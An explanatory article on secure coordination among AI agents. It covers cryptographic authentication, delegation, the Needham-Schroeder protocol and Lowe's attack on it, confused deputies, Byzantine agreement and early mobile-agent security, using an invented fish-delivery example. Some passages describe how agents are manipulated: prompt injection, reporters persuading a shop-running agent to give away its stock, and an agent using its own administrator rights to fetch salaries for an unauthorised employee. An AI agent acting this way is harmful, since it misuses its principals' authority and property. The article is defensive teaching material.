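# Secure coordination among AI agents in digital and physical systems

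## What agents must establish before they can act together

Secure coordination among AI agents is the problem of how software agents that work for different people and firms can order work from one another, spend money and direct machines when they have no good reason to trust one another's claims. The field draws on computer security, distributed computing and robotics, and many of its questions are older than language models. Banks, for example, have long needed to know whether a letter came from the customer and whether the clerk who signed it was authorized to do so.

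### Agents, principals and coordination

An AI agent is software built around a language model that chooses and carries out actions, through tools or machines, with limited human supervision. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) use much the same definition in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An agent works in a loop, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. The language model plans a step, the surrounding software turns the plan into an action such as sending a message or calling a booking system, and the result becomes input for the next step. Reid and colleagues do not count a program that calls a model once and prints the answer as an agent, because it has no such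 loop. The loop matters for security because anything that comes back from outside, such as a supplier's email, becomes input to the agent's next decision.

The principal is the person, organisation or agent on whose behalf an agent acts. Reid and colleagues reserve the term for humans and organisations, since somebody must answer for what the agent does. The broader definition is useful when one agent delegates to another, but a person or organisation must still be responsible at the top of the chain of delegation.

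*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful definition of a multi-agent system: a network of two or more autonomous AI agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact either by communicating directly or by changing a shared environment. Typically the agents also vary in how autonomous they are, can pursue their own objectives or those of their principals, and can adapt to what the others do. Two agents that edit the same calendar therefore form a multi-agent system even if they never exchange a message, as do two agents whose principals want different things.

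Agents coordinate when they find a partner, settle terms and check the result. *Scaling Trust* (2026), a plan from the British public research funder ARIA, defines coordination as the ability to negotiate, verify and mobilise despite competing objectives, unequal information and hostile surroundings. ARIA distinguishes coordination from intelligence (being capable enough for the task) and alignment (matching the principal's preferences), and expects progress on it even with agents that are weak in both.

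### A delivery

In an invented example, a small food shop's purchasing agent orders refrigerated delivery of a crate of fish from a courier firm. The shop's owner has told the agent to spend at most $100 on a delivery and to insist that the fish stays at or below 4 °C. The courier's dispatch agent quotes a price, accepts the order and sends a robot with a cooled compartment. The robot collects the crate from a cold store, drives to the shop and opens its lid at the back door.

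Reid and colleagues report that in mid-2026, agents from the company Pactum were negotiating with suppliers for Walmart within set limits, and agents from HappyRobot were negotiating freight rates and booking lorries for firms including DHL. In both cases the other side was still mostly human. They also found few agents connected to one another by design within single firms, though they consulted only a selection of companies. Mastercard has launched a service through which agents complete transactions with one another, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). As of July, companies were still working out how much authority the software should have, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

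If the shop owned the courier, one firm could inspect both agents, read both sets of logs and switch either agent off. Because they are separate firms, neither can inspect or switch off the other's agent, and each firm's logs and identity systems cover only its own operations. Commitments are also harder to reverse between firms. Once the purchasing agent has placed the order, the shop cannot undo it alone; it needs the courier's cooperation, a contract clause or a court, all of which work at human speed. Reid and colleagues add that two firms can use the same field name to mean different things, a more mundane problem that may well cause more trouble day to day. "Delivered" may mean that the robot reached the door, or that a person took the crate. NIST's draft starts with agents inside an enterprise, where there is more control and visibility, and leaves external agents from untrusted sources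 for later, so its first project would not cover this delivery.

A conventional booking system accepts only an address, a time and a temperature. Agents can exchange ordinary sentences, so they can also settle things that no form anticipated, such as whether the robot could wait at the side gate because the back door is blocked. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues regard free-form communication as essential for agents to handle varied tasks, but also as an opening for new threats. Facts, requests and instructions all arrive as text, and a language model cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

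When an agent controls a robot, its mistakes may be impossible to reverse. An administrator can restore a wrong database entry from a backup, but not fish that has spent two hours at 20 °C. Physical harm can also occur without an attacker. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva describe a hypothetical case in which agents running a laboratory experiment on dangerous pathogens fail to coordinate on biosafety standards and accidentally release the pathogens. They cite as a precedent the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and contributed to a 15-minute fall in the US stock market that cost about $1 trillion. Those algorithms were far simpler than today's agents, so the case shows only that automated systems can do damage together without anyone intending it.

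### Five questions

Before the two firms can rely on the delivery, they need answers to five questions.

1. *Who is speaking?* An order arrives in the shop's name. A stranger who has copied the shop's access key could have sent it, and it would look exactly the same.
2. *For whom?* Suppose the purchasing agent is a rented service that buys for thirty shops. The dispatch agent may know for certain that it is dealing with that service and still bill the wrong shop.
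3. *With what authority?* At nine the agent checks its $100 limit, at noon the owner lowers the limit to $50, and at six the agent commits the shop to a $90 job. Reid and colleagues call this an unsanctioned transaction, and often trace such cases to systems that check authority when a task starts and not again when the agent acts.
4. *Can the content be believed?* The dispatch agent promises a compartment at 4 °C, but the robot's cooler broke yesterday.
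5. *Did the act take place?* The robot reports a completed delivery, and the crate is standing at a neighbour's door.

An agent can check who is speaking, for which principal and with what authority by looking up records of issued keys and granted permissions. The state of the cooler is not recorded until a person or device measures it, and the agent must then decide whether to trust the measurement.

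### The basic tools

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. A public procedure H turns an order m of any length into a string H(m) of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same order always gives the same string, changing a single digit gives a quite different one, and with a sound procedure nobody can in practice find two orders that share a hash. A party that has kept the hash of the agreed terms can therefore check whether the terms it is later shown are the same, but the hash does not show who wrote them.

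A *public-key signature* supplies that. The purchasing agent has a pair of keys. It keeps the secret key, *sk*, and gives the public key, *pk*, to everyone. It computes a signature from the secret key and the hash of the order, s = Sign(*sk*, H(m)). The dispatch agent then runs Verify(*pk*, H(m), s), which succeeds only if the matching secret key produced the signature and the order has not changed since. An old signed order would still pass this check, so each order also needs a serial number or a time to stop somebody from sending it again.

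The dispatch agent still has to know that *pk* belongs to the shop and not to an impostor using the shop's name. A *certificate* is a signed statement of who owns a key, with an expiry date, issued by a third party that both sides already accept. It is only as reliable as that third party's checks.

A *token* is a piece of data that a service issues, usually after checks like these, and that the holder presents with later requests to avoid repeating them. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, including thieves. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Fisher and Galluzzo, warns that agents carry such tokens across networks and tools, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. The remedy is proof of possession, in which the service ties the token to a key and the holder must show control of that key with each request,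 so a stolen token is useless without the key.

*Encryption in transit* scrambles messages so that only the two ends can read them. The two ends either already share a secret key or use public-private key pairs to agree on one. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard behind secure web pages, uses key pairs. In mutual TLS, both ends present certificates. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that mutual TLS authenticates only one channel between two endpoints, while an agent's request often travels through several intermediaries, and those past the first cannot see who made the original request. The robot can have a secure connection to the courier's server and still be unable to tell from it whether the shop ordered anything.

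### Six terms that are easy to confuse

| Term | The question it answers | In the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Which party is this meant to be? | The order names the shop's purchasing agent |
| Authentication | Is it really that party? | The dispatch agent verifies the signature and the certificate |
| Authorization | May this party do this particular thing? | The courier's system checks that the agent may book on the shop's account |
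| Delegation | How much of whose authority has it received? | The shop lets the agent spend up to $100 a delivery until Friday |
| Attestation | What is running, and in what state? | The robot's computer sends signed evidence of its software version |
| Trust | How far will one party rely on another? | The shop releases the fish before it has seen a temperature reading |

Delegation causes the most confusion because it is close to both identity binding and ownership. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes delegation, which limits the authority an agent receives, from identity binding, which establishes on whose behalf the agent acts. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes delegation from ownership with an example in which Alice owns an agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 during a set period. The permission lapses when the period ends, or earlier if Alice revokes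 it, but she remains the accountable owner throughout.

Authority is harder to trace when it passes along a chain, here from the shop to its purchasing agent, then to the dispatch agent and the robot. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) models each step as a function delegate(s₁, s₂, t) → P, where P is the set of permissions that s₁ transfers to s₂ at time t. It also sets conditions for the whole chain. Each agent's authority must have limits that an auditor can check. Authority must not accumulate along the way, so the robot cannot end up with more than the shop gave. Actions further down the chain must require the shop's permission, but that permission alone must not be enough, since the courier has its own rules about where its robots may drive. The delegation must also be revocable at any link. The paper finds no widely deployed system that meets all these conditions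 for agents that delegate to one another on their own.

Attestation can give the shop evidence that the dispatch agent runs a certain version of a certain model. The shop still cannot infer from this what the agent will do, because, as *AI Identity* observes, the same prompt can lead to materially different actions on successive runs. Finally, Reid and colleagues define trust as a stance that one party takes towards another, and trustworthiness as the property that would justify it. Trust in this sense is not a mechanism. It may rest on direct knowledge, on a third party who vouches, or on past behaviour, which a dishonest party can fake by behaving well for long enough.

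### Who might spoil the delivery

Security engineers start with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they could do, and which protections should hold despite the attack. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues build a long taxonomy of multi-agent threats on this basis, but five kinds of adversary are enough for the delivery.

An *outsider* has no account with either firm and tries to read, alter or block their messages. An *impostor* claims to be the shop's agent. A *dishonest counterparty* is the courier itself, trading under its real name but charging for cooling it does not provide. A *compromised insider* is a genuine participant that an attacker has taken over, such as a dispatch agent that runs on a hacked server and still has all its keys. When several of these are present, analysts usually assume the worst case, in which they all work together under one adversary.

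The last kind is an *honest agent that somebody has misled*. It is trying to do what its principal asked, but its actions have the same effects as an adversary's. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded an AI agent running a small shop to give away its entire stock, including a games console and a live fish. A related failure is the confused deputy, in which a party that lacks a permission gets an agent that has it to act on that party's behalf. Such failures make ARIA's separation of coordination from intelligence and alignment harder to maintain, because even the best-designed contract is little use to an agent that can be persuaded to sign anything.

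Authentication distinguishes those who hold a key from those who do not. It works well against outsiders and impostors, who lack the key, although an outsider can still jam the robot's radio link and an impostor with a stolen bearer token will pass. But a dishonest courier, a hacked dispatch agent and a misled purchasing agent all hold genuine keys, so every message they send verifies correctly. Authentication confirms where a temperature reading came from, not whether it is true. It also does not show how many parties are behind the keys. In an open market, one party can mount a Sybil attack by registering fifty courier firms, each of which will authenticate.

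If a courier is dishonest, a signature still helps afterward, because the shop can use it to show what the firm promised. This works only if agents sign under their own identities. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that most current deployments reuse the credentials of a person or a service account, which makes it difficult or impossible to tell which agent in a chain performed an action. NIST also says that people commonly give their own credentials to agents, and that a business serving these customers may struggle to tell the agent from the human.

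## Authentication and agreement among computers, 1978 to 1999

The shop's purchasing agent and the courier's dispatch agent each need the other's public key. Each also needs to know that the other is taking part now, and that nobody is replaying old messages. Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, showed how two computers could establish this on a network with no central machine in charge. They assumed that an intruder could place a computer on every path through the network and copy, alter, replay or invent messages, and they considered this the only safe assumption for a designer. They also assumed that each party computes in a secure environment, so the intruder does not control the machines at either end.

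### The Needham-Schroeder protocol

The public-key version relies on an authentication server, S, which holds everyone's public keys. Everyone already has S's own public key. A is the purchasing agent and B is the dispatch agent, and their public keys are Ka and Kb. Enc(Kb; x) means x encrypted so that only B can read it, and Sign(S; x) means x signed by S. Na and Nb are *nonces*, random numbers that A and B each generate for a single use.

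| Step | Message | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → S: A, B | A asks for B's public key |
| 2 | S → A: Sign(S; Kb, B) | The server returns the key together with B's name |
| 3 | A → B: Enc(Kb; Na, A) | A sends B its name and a nonce |
| 4 | B → S: B, A | B asks for A's public key |
| 5 | S → B: Sign(S; Ka, A) | The server returns the key together with A's name |
| 6 | B → A: Enc(Ka; Na, Nb) | B returns A's nonce and adds its own |
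| 7 | A → B: Enc(Kb; Nb) | A returns B's nonce |

The server's replies contain nothing secret. The server signs them to stop an intruder from substituting another key, and the name in the reply shows A that nobody changed the request on its way to the server. When message 6 returns Na, A concludes that it came from B, because only B could have decrypted message 3. B draws the same conclusion about A when message 7 returns Nb. Agents that deal with each other often can store each other's keys and skip messages 1, 2, 4 and 5.

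In 1981, Denning and Sacco pointed out that nothing in the server's replies shows that a key is current, so an intruder could replay an old reply containing a key that has since leaked. Adding a timestamp to the reply solves this. In the version with shared secret keys, an enemy who obtained one old session key could pose as the other party indefinitely, a related problem that *Authentication Revisited* set out to fix. Needham and Schroeder had warned that such protocols are "prone to extremely subtle errors" that normal operation is unlikely to reveal.

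### Lowe's attack and repair

Seventeen years after the protocol appeared, Lowe found an error of that kind and described it in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (1995). Lowe assumed that everyone already had the right public keys, so only messages 3, 6 and 7 were needed. The intruder, I, is an ordinary user with its own key, and other users sometimes contact it for legitimate reasons. In the delivery example, the intruder could be a dishonest ice supplier from which the purchasing agent wants a quote.

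1. A opens a normal session with the supplier: Enc(Ki; Na, A).
2. The supplier decrypts this, re-encrypts the contents for the courier and sends them on in A's name: Enc(Kb; Na, A).
3. The courier's agent replies to A as the protocol requires: Enc(Ka; Na, Nb). The supplier intercepts the reply but cannot read it.
4. The supplier forwards it to A unopened. It looks exactly like the reply that A expects from the supplier.
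5. A decrypts it and returns the second nonce to the supplier: Enc(Ki; Nb).
6. The supplier now knows Nb and sends it to the courier: Enc(Kb; Nb).

The dispatch agent concludes that it has a session with the shop, although the shop never contacted it. Needham and Schroeder had suggested that the two parties could use the nonces as shared secrets to authenticate later messages. The supplier now has both nonces, so it could book deliveries in the shop's name and at the shop's expense. In Lowe's example, B is a bank, and the intruder instructs it in A's name to transfer £1,000 to the intruder's account.

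The protocol failed because message 6 does not include the sender's name. The supplier did not have to break a cipher, guess a nonce or learn anyone's secret key. Lowe's repair adds the name, so that message 6 becomes Enc(Ka; B, Na, Nb). If the supplier forwards this version, A finds the courier's name where it expects the supplier's and stops. Lowe presented the change as an instance of a rule that Abadi and Needham had published the year before, which says that a message should name a party if its meaning depends on who that party is.

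At first Lowe could only conjecture that the repaired protocol was safe. *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (Lowe, 1996) applied an automatic checker to a formal model of the protocol. The checker found the attack on the original version and none on the repaired version in a small system, and Lowe then proved that the result holds for a system of any size. *Mechanized proofs of security protocols* (1997) added computer-checked proofs about both versions, which took only 30 hours to produce. These analyses assumed perfect encryption, which nobody can break without the key. *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks* (Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner, 2008) replaced that assumption with real cryptography and proved the repaired protocol secure, thirty years after the original protocol appeared. Designers of agent protocols therefore need to analyse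 the order and wording of the messages even when all the signatures and encryption are sound.

### When one party speaks for another

The cold store that holds the shop's fish has a contract with the courier firm, but a robot comes to request the crate, using its own key. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) developed a small logic for such cases and built a working system on it at Digital Equipment Corporation. The central relation is "speaks for". A speaks for B, written A ⇒ B, if whenever A says something, we can believe that B says it too. The relation can be chained, so if A ⇒ B and B ⇒ C, then A ⇒ C. A *handoff rule* creates new relations. If a party that speaks for B says that C speaks for B, then C does.

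Let F be the courier firm with key Kf, R the robot with key Kr, and s the request "release the crate". The cold store can then reason as follows:

1. Kf ⇒ F, according to the firm's certificate.
2. Kf says that R ⇒ F, in a statement the firm has signed. By the handoff rule, R ⇒ F.
3. Kr ⇒ R, according to the robot's certificate. Chained with line 2, this gives Kr ⇒ F.
4. Kr says s, so F says s.

The request therefore counts as the firm's, and the store can check whether the firm is entitled to collect the crate. Each premise has an expiry date, and the conclusion expires as soon as any premise does.

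The plain "speaks for" relation grants too much authority. Line 2 covers everything the robot says, so the robot could also cancel the firm's contract with the store. Lampson and colleagues noted that the general rule behind handoffs is too powerful when the party handing off authority is a group. If every employee speaks for the group of employees, any one of them can add an outsider to it. The researchers suggested versions of the relation limited to certain statements, such as requests to read a file.

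For delegation they introduced a separate identity, "B for A", which here means the robot acting for the firm. The store can give "the robot for the firm" the right to collect crates and nothing else. The firm must grant the delegation and the robot must accept it. The robot must then quote the firm in each request, which keeps it from using the firm's authority by mistake. The suggested lifetime of a delegation is about 30 minutes, after which the robot has to ask for a renewal, so the firm can revoke the delegation by not renewing it.

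The logic also distinguishes quoting from speaking. If the purchasing agent says that the owner has approved a price, this establishes only that the agent said so, since it may be mistaken or lying. The logic assumes that the encryption, the hardware and each machine's operating system can be trusted. The derivation above is equally valid if somebody has tricked the robot into signing the request.

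### The confused deputy

A program can misuse its authority even when nobody has stolen a key or tampered with its code. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers ran a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write in the system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. The operating system allowed the compiler to overwrite the bills because it had permission to write in that directory.

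Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse file names in the system directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and somebody would have to keep a list of them up to date. The code had been correct when it was written, and became wrong only when the operators added the permission. The compiler acted for both the customer and the operators, and had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for a particular action.

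Tymshare's programmers first added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities. But some programs soon needed more than two, and some kinds of permission had nothing to do with files. Hardy preferred to use *capabilities*, references that both identify an object and authorize their holder to use it. The customer passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer who may not write to the billing file has no capability for it to pass on, so the trick fails without any check of names. Hardy had a commercial interest in this solution, since his company, Key Logic, made an operating system based on capabilities. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different, and gave the first formal definition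 of a program free of such attacks.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. An agent is a confused deputy when it uses its own permission to access a resource for a user who lacks that permission. In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent looks it up with its own administrator rights. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that prompt injection closely resembles this problem, although the party steering the agent in a prompt injection may have no account at all.

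Capabilities help less with a language model than they did with the compiler. The compiler's programmer could write code that always used the customer's capability for debugging output and the operators' capability for statistics. A purchasing agent with capabilities for the shop's bank account and a supplier's order form chooses between them as it runs, and the supplier's text can influence that choice. The shop can still limit the damage by giving the agent only the capabilities its task requires.

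### The Byzantine generals

The exchanges described so far each involved two parties. Different difficulties arise when several computers must reach one decision and some of them may send false information. In the late 1970s, engineers at the research institute SRI were working on a computer that had to keep running when parts of it failed. According to a later note by Lamport, people then generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one by majority vote. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that they could not if the faulty processor sent conflicting information to the other two.

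In 1982 Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold the result as a story about an army camped around an enemy city. Lamport had noticed how much attention another problem owed to a good story, and first made the generals Albanian before a colleague suggested that Albanians might object. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, who can exchange messages, and some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. The army needs a procedure that meets two conditions:

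- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

No such procedure exists for a commander and two lieutenants if one of the three is a traitor and messages are unsigned. Suppose each lieutenant tells the other what the commander said. Three situations are enough to show the problem.

| The traitor | Commander tells Lieutenant 1 | Commander tells Lieutenant 2 | Lieutenant 2 reports to 1 | Lieutenant 1 reports to 2 |
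|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | attack | attack | "retreat" | "attack" |
| Commander | attack | retreat | "retreat" | "attack" |
| Lieutenant 1 | retreat | retreat | "retreat" | "attack" |

When Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, Lieutenant 1 must attack, because a loyal commander ordered it. But Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages when the commander is the traitor, and so must attack then too. Likewise, Lieutenant 2 must retreat when Lieutenant 1 is the traitor, and cannot tell that case from one in which the commander is the traitor. So when the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats. Further rounds of messages do not help if the traitor lies consistently. Although the conclusion is correct, Lamport and colleagues advised readers to distrust such informal arguments and referred them to the rigorous proof in the 1980 paper.

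The bound for m traitors follows by contradiction. If a procedure let 3m generals withstand m traitors, three generals could use it by each simulating m of them. If one of the three were a traitor, at most m of the simulated generals would be traitors, so the procedure would let three generals withstand one traitor, which is impossible with unsigned messages. Withstanding m traitors with unsigned messages therefore requires at least 3m + 1 generals.

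Four generals can reach agreement if one of them is a traitor. The commander sends an order, each of the three lieutenants relays it to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three values it then holds. If one lieutenant lies, the two loyal ones each have two correct values out of three. If the commander sends three different orders, the lieutenants relay them faithfully, so all three hold the same set and reach the same result. To tolerate more traitors, the generals apply the relaying procedure recursively, which takes many more messages. With n generals and m traitors, the last round alone can take (n − 1)(n − 2) … (n − m − 1) messages, which is 6 for one traitor among four generals and 3,024 for three among ten.

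Signatures change the bound because a traitor can no longer misreport what a loyal general said. With three generals, if the commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants can exchange the signed orders and see that the commander is a traitor. They then apply the same fixed rule, such as retreating whenever orders conflict. Lamport and colleagues proved that with signatures the problem can be solved for any number of traitors, m. The problem is only meaningful with at least m + 2 generals, since with fewer there are not two loyal generals who need to agree.

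In his note on the 1980 paper, Lamport gives a higher figure, 2m + 1 processors with signatures. The sound processors are then in the majority, as they must be if the system decides by voting on their results. Lamport adds that signatures in this work were partly a metaphor. A simple check code is enough to guard against random breakdowns, and real cryptography is necessary only against an intelligent adversary.

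The term *Byzantine fault* now covers any arbitrary misbehaviour by a participant, in robots as well as computers. Lamport and colleagues pointed out that if a broken radar sends every processor the same meaningless value, the processors will agree on it. Likewise, if the sensor in the courier's robot is stuck at 3 °C, ten computers can agree on that reading while the fish spoils. Several independent sensors would help, but the processors would still have to run an agreement procedure on the sensors' readings.

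### Practical Byzantine fault tolerance

The generals' procedures need to detect when a message is missing, which in practice requires synchronized clocks and a known maximum delay. On the internet, an attacker can slow an honest computer until the others mistake it for a faulty one. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presented a protocol that keeps its records consistent however late messages arrive. It runs a service on several computers, called replicas, which must all carry out the same requests in the same order. For example, several firms could each run a replica that holds a copy of a shared delivery ledger.

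Castro and Liskov's protocol needs n = 3f + 1 replicas in all to tolerate up to f faulty ones. Because f replicas may never answer, the protocol must be able to continue after n − f answers. But the missing replicas may be correct and only slow, so f of the answers received may be false. The correct answers, at least n − 2f, must outnumber the f false ones, so n must be greater than 3f.

One replica, the primary, proposes the order of requests. For each request the replicas go through three phases:

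1. *Pre-prepare.* The primary gives the request a sequence number and sends it to the others.
2. *Prepare.* Each replica that accepts the number tells all the rest. A replica counts the request as prepared when it has the primary's proposal and 2f matching messages from other replicas. Two different requests cannot both get the same number this way, because at least one honest replica would have had to vote for both.
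3. *Commit.* Each prepared replica announces this, and a replica carries out the request once it has 2f + 1 such announcements and has finished all earlier requests.

The client accepts a result when f + 1 replicas have returned it, since at least one of them must be non-faulty. With four replicas and f = 1, two matching results are enough.

A faulty primary might send nothing, or propose different orders to different replicas. The replicas therefore run timers, and if a request takes too long, they make the next replica in a fixed rotation the primary. They carry over proof of what they had prepared, so that a new primary cannot rewrite the ledger. Faulty replicas alone are too few to force a change of primary, and there can be at most f faulty primaries in a row. Delays can stall the service, but it resumes as long as they do not keep growing indefinitely.

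Castro and Liskov built a file service this way and found it 3% slower than a standard unreplicated one. Much of the speed came from replacing most signatures with message authentication codes, short checksums that depend on a shared secret key. A code took about 10 microseconds to compute, against 43 milliseconds for a signature on the same kind of processor. The 3% applies only to normal operation, because the test version did not yet include the change of primary. The protocol does not prevent a faulty replica from leaking everything it stores, or a client with write permission from filling the ledger with rubbish.

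### Assumptions that language models strain

All this work divides participants into sound ones, which follow fixed rules, and faulty ones. Castro and Liskov's replicas must be deterministic, meaning that the same request in the same state always produces the same result. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so differing answers do not show that any agent is faulty. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) classifies agents as reliable, faulty or adversarial, which allows for an honest agent that is wrong.

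*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the classical guarantees do not apply to such agents, because they are random and opaque and because compromises spread among them. This seems too strong, since ordinary deterministic software can run the protocol and count the votes while the model only proposes ledger entries. Honest replicas are then still guaranteed to hold the same ledger, though the guarantee does not cover the quality of the entries. Castro and Liskov faced a mild form of this problem with file timestamps, which depend on each computer's clock. They had the primary propose a value and the other replicas apply a fixed rule to decide whether it was acceptable. A rule that checks a price against a $100 limit is easy to write, but it is hard to write one that judges a supplier's excuse.

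The limit on the number of faulty parties is more of a problem, because it is useful only if failures are largely independent. Castro and Liskov therefore advised operators to give each replica different software, a different password and a different administrator. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs still failed together, and expects the same of language models that share training data, prompts or reference documents. It therefore chooses groups of validators by how strongly their errors correlate, not by number alone. A system of four agents designed to tolerate one faulty agent may fail if all four run on the same model, because one misleading sentence in an email could fool them all. The survey adds that attacks can spread from agent to agent, so the number of compromised agents may also rise during operation.

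Whether language models can reach consensus by exchanging messages has become a research subject of its own, as in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026). *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of models often tolerated more malicious members than the one-third bound allows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they tolerated up to six, or 85.7%, which implies groups of seven with only one honest agent and no other honest agent for it to agree with. An agent that can solve the problem itself can ignore what the others say, whereas a lieutenant cannot work out what the commander ordered. The bound concerns the worst case over all possible lies, so good average results on problems with checkable answers do not contradict it.

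Finally, the participants must know who the members are. Castro and Liskov's replicas hold one another's public keys from the start, and even *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* assumes a fixed set of agents with fixed links, but in an open market agents come and go. The formula 3f + 1 also counts identities rather than firms, so a dishonest firm that uses a Sybil attack to control two of four replicas exceeds the limit of one faulty replica.

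## Software agents that travel, trade and rate one another, 1994 to 2010

Castro and Liskov's replicas held one another's keys before they exchanged any requests. In the 1990s, other researchers wanted software agents to find one another on the open internet, share knowledge and buy things without prior introduction. These agents had no language model; they followed rules that programmers wrote by hand and communicated in formal languages with fixed vocabularies.

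In August 1994 someone asked an internet discussion group about security for software agents. Finin (1994), a computer scientist at the University of Maryland Baltimore County, replied in *Re: security and intelligent agents across networks*, "I don't think much has been done." Finin added that the issues depend on whether agents stay in place and exchange messages, or move between machines and run on each one.

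### Agents that exchange messages

Finin was working on KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. A KQML message opens with a word for what the sender is doing, such as "ask-all" or "tell", followed by fields for the sender, the receiver and the content. Thirunavukkarasu, Finin and Mayfield (1995), in *Secret Agents*, proposed extra fields and message types for security, with *Star Wars* characters as the agents. R2D2 proves its identity to C3PO as follows:

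1. R2D2 announces that it wants to authenticate itself.
2. C3PO encrypts a random string with R2D2's long-term key and sends it.
3. R2D2 decrypts the string and returns it with an encrypted hash of the message. It adds an ID for its next message and, if it likes, a cheaper key for the rest of the session.
4. C3PO checks the string and the hash, and confirms.

Each later message carries the ID agreed in the previous message and a new, encrypted ID for the next. Each ID works only once, so C3PO can detect a replayed message without a synchronized clock. The method requires messages to arrive in order, and it cannot protect broadcasts because the sender has not agreed on an ID with receivers it does not know. An agent without cryptography could have a trusted friend create the challenge and check the reply.

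An optional "authenticator" agent stored everyone's keys, but first registrations were open to impersonation. An attacker who learned that one agent obeyed another, and that the second had not yet registered, could register under the second agent's name. Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues advised anyone worried about this to handle first registrations outside KQML. Their design also did not support delegation, so an agent could verify who sent a message but not whether the sender was authorized to act for another agent. Lampson and colleagues had published a logic for such cases three years earlier.

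The 1995 design was a proposal that nobody had yet implemented. *Secure Knowledge Query Manipulation Language* (1998) found that the standard agent languages still lacked what agents needed to cooperate securely across organisations, and proposed another extension.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body established in 1996 and registered in Geneva, specified platforms on which agents from different makers could work together. Each platform had a directory of services and a management agent that kept a register of names. FIPA's 1998 security specification let a sender mark a message's envelope "confidentiality high" and leave the encryption to the platform. The management agent used key pairs to authenticate registered agents. Poslad and Calisti's *Towards improved trust and security in FIPA agent platforms* states that no FIPA-based system had been reported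 to use this model. FIPA lists the specification as obsolete and names no successor.

Without mandatory authentication, an impostor could wait for an agent to crash and take over the agent's name before it recovered. A malicious provider could fill the directory's storage with one enormous service description. The directory also gave providers' details to anyone who asked.

Poslad and Calisti summarised the arguments inside the field for leaving security out. Some people thought security belonged in the underlying network software, or that no single design would suit every application. Others pointed out that agents inside a company's own network were cooperative. Poslad and Calisti replied that an agent that knows what protection it has can decide which messages are worth encrypting and can report breaches more accurately.

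FIPA asked for requirements and suggestions in March 2001, according to UMBC AgentWeb's *Security* (2005). FIPA's message format of August 2001 had one optional security field, which named the software that had encrypted the message. Borselius and Mitchell noted in *Securing FIPA agent communication* that a message named its sender, but nothing in the format proved the name genuine or the message unaltered, and that the leading platforms did not support even the encryption field. They suggested wrapping messages in OpenPGP, an existing format for encrypted and signed email. This required no change to FIPA's specifications if the agents did the wrapping themselves.

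The cryptography was available, but Borselius and Mitchell found it harder to decide whether an agent should hold its own key or leave it with the platform, since the computer that runs an agent has, in theory, full control over that agent.

### The malicious host

A mobile agent is a program that can move from one computer to another while it runs, taking along its code and its state (the values it has stored and its current place in the program). To search a large database, for example, it can be more efficient to send a small program to the data than to send the data to the program. The computer that receives the agent, called the host, needs protection because it is running a stranger's code. Ordinary techniques for isolating programs help protect the host, but protecting the agent from the host is much harder.

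*Security for Mobile Agents* (Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, 1996) illustrates how servers can tamper with an agent. In its example, a customer's agent visits the servers of two competing airlines, compares fares and books a flight. The second airline's server can raise the first airline's fare in the agent's memory, or make the agent skip ahead to the part of its program that books with the second airline. The first airline's server can change the number of seats from two to 100 before the agent leaves. The agent will then reserve 100 seats on the second airline's cheaper flight, and later customers will find that flight full.

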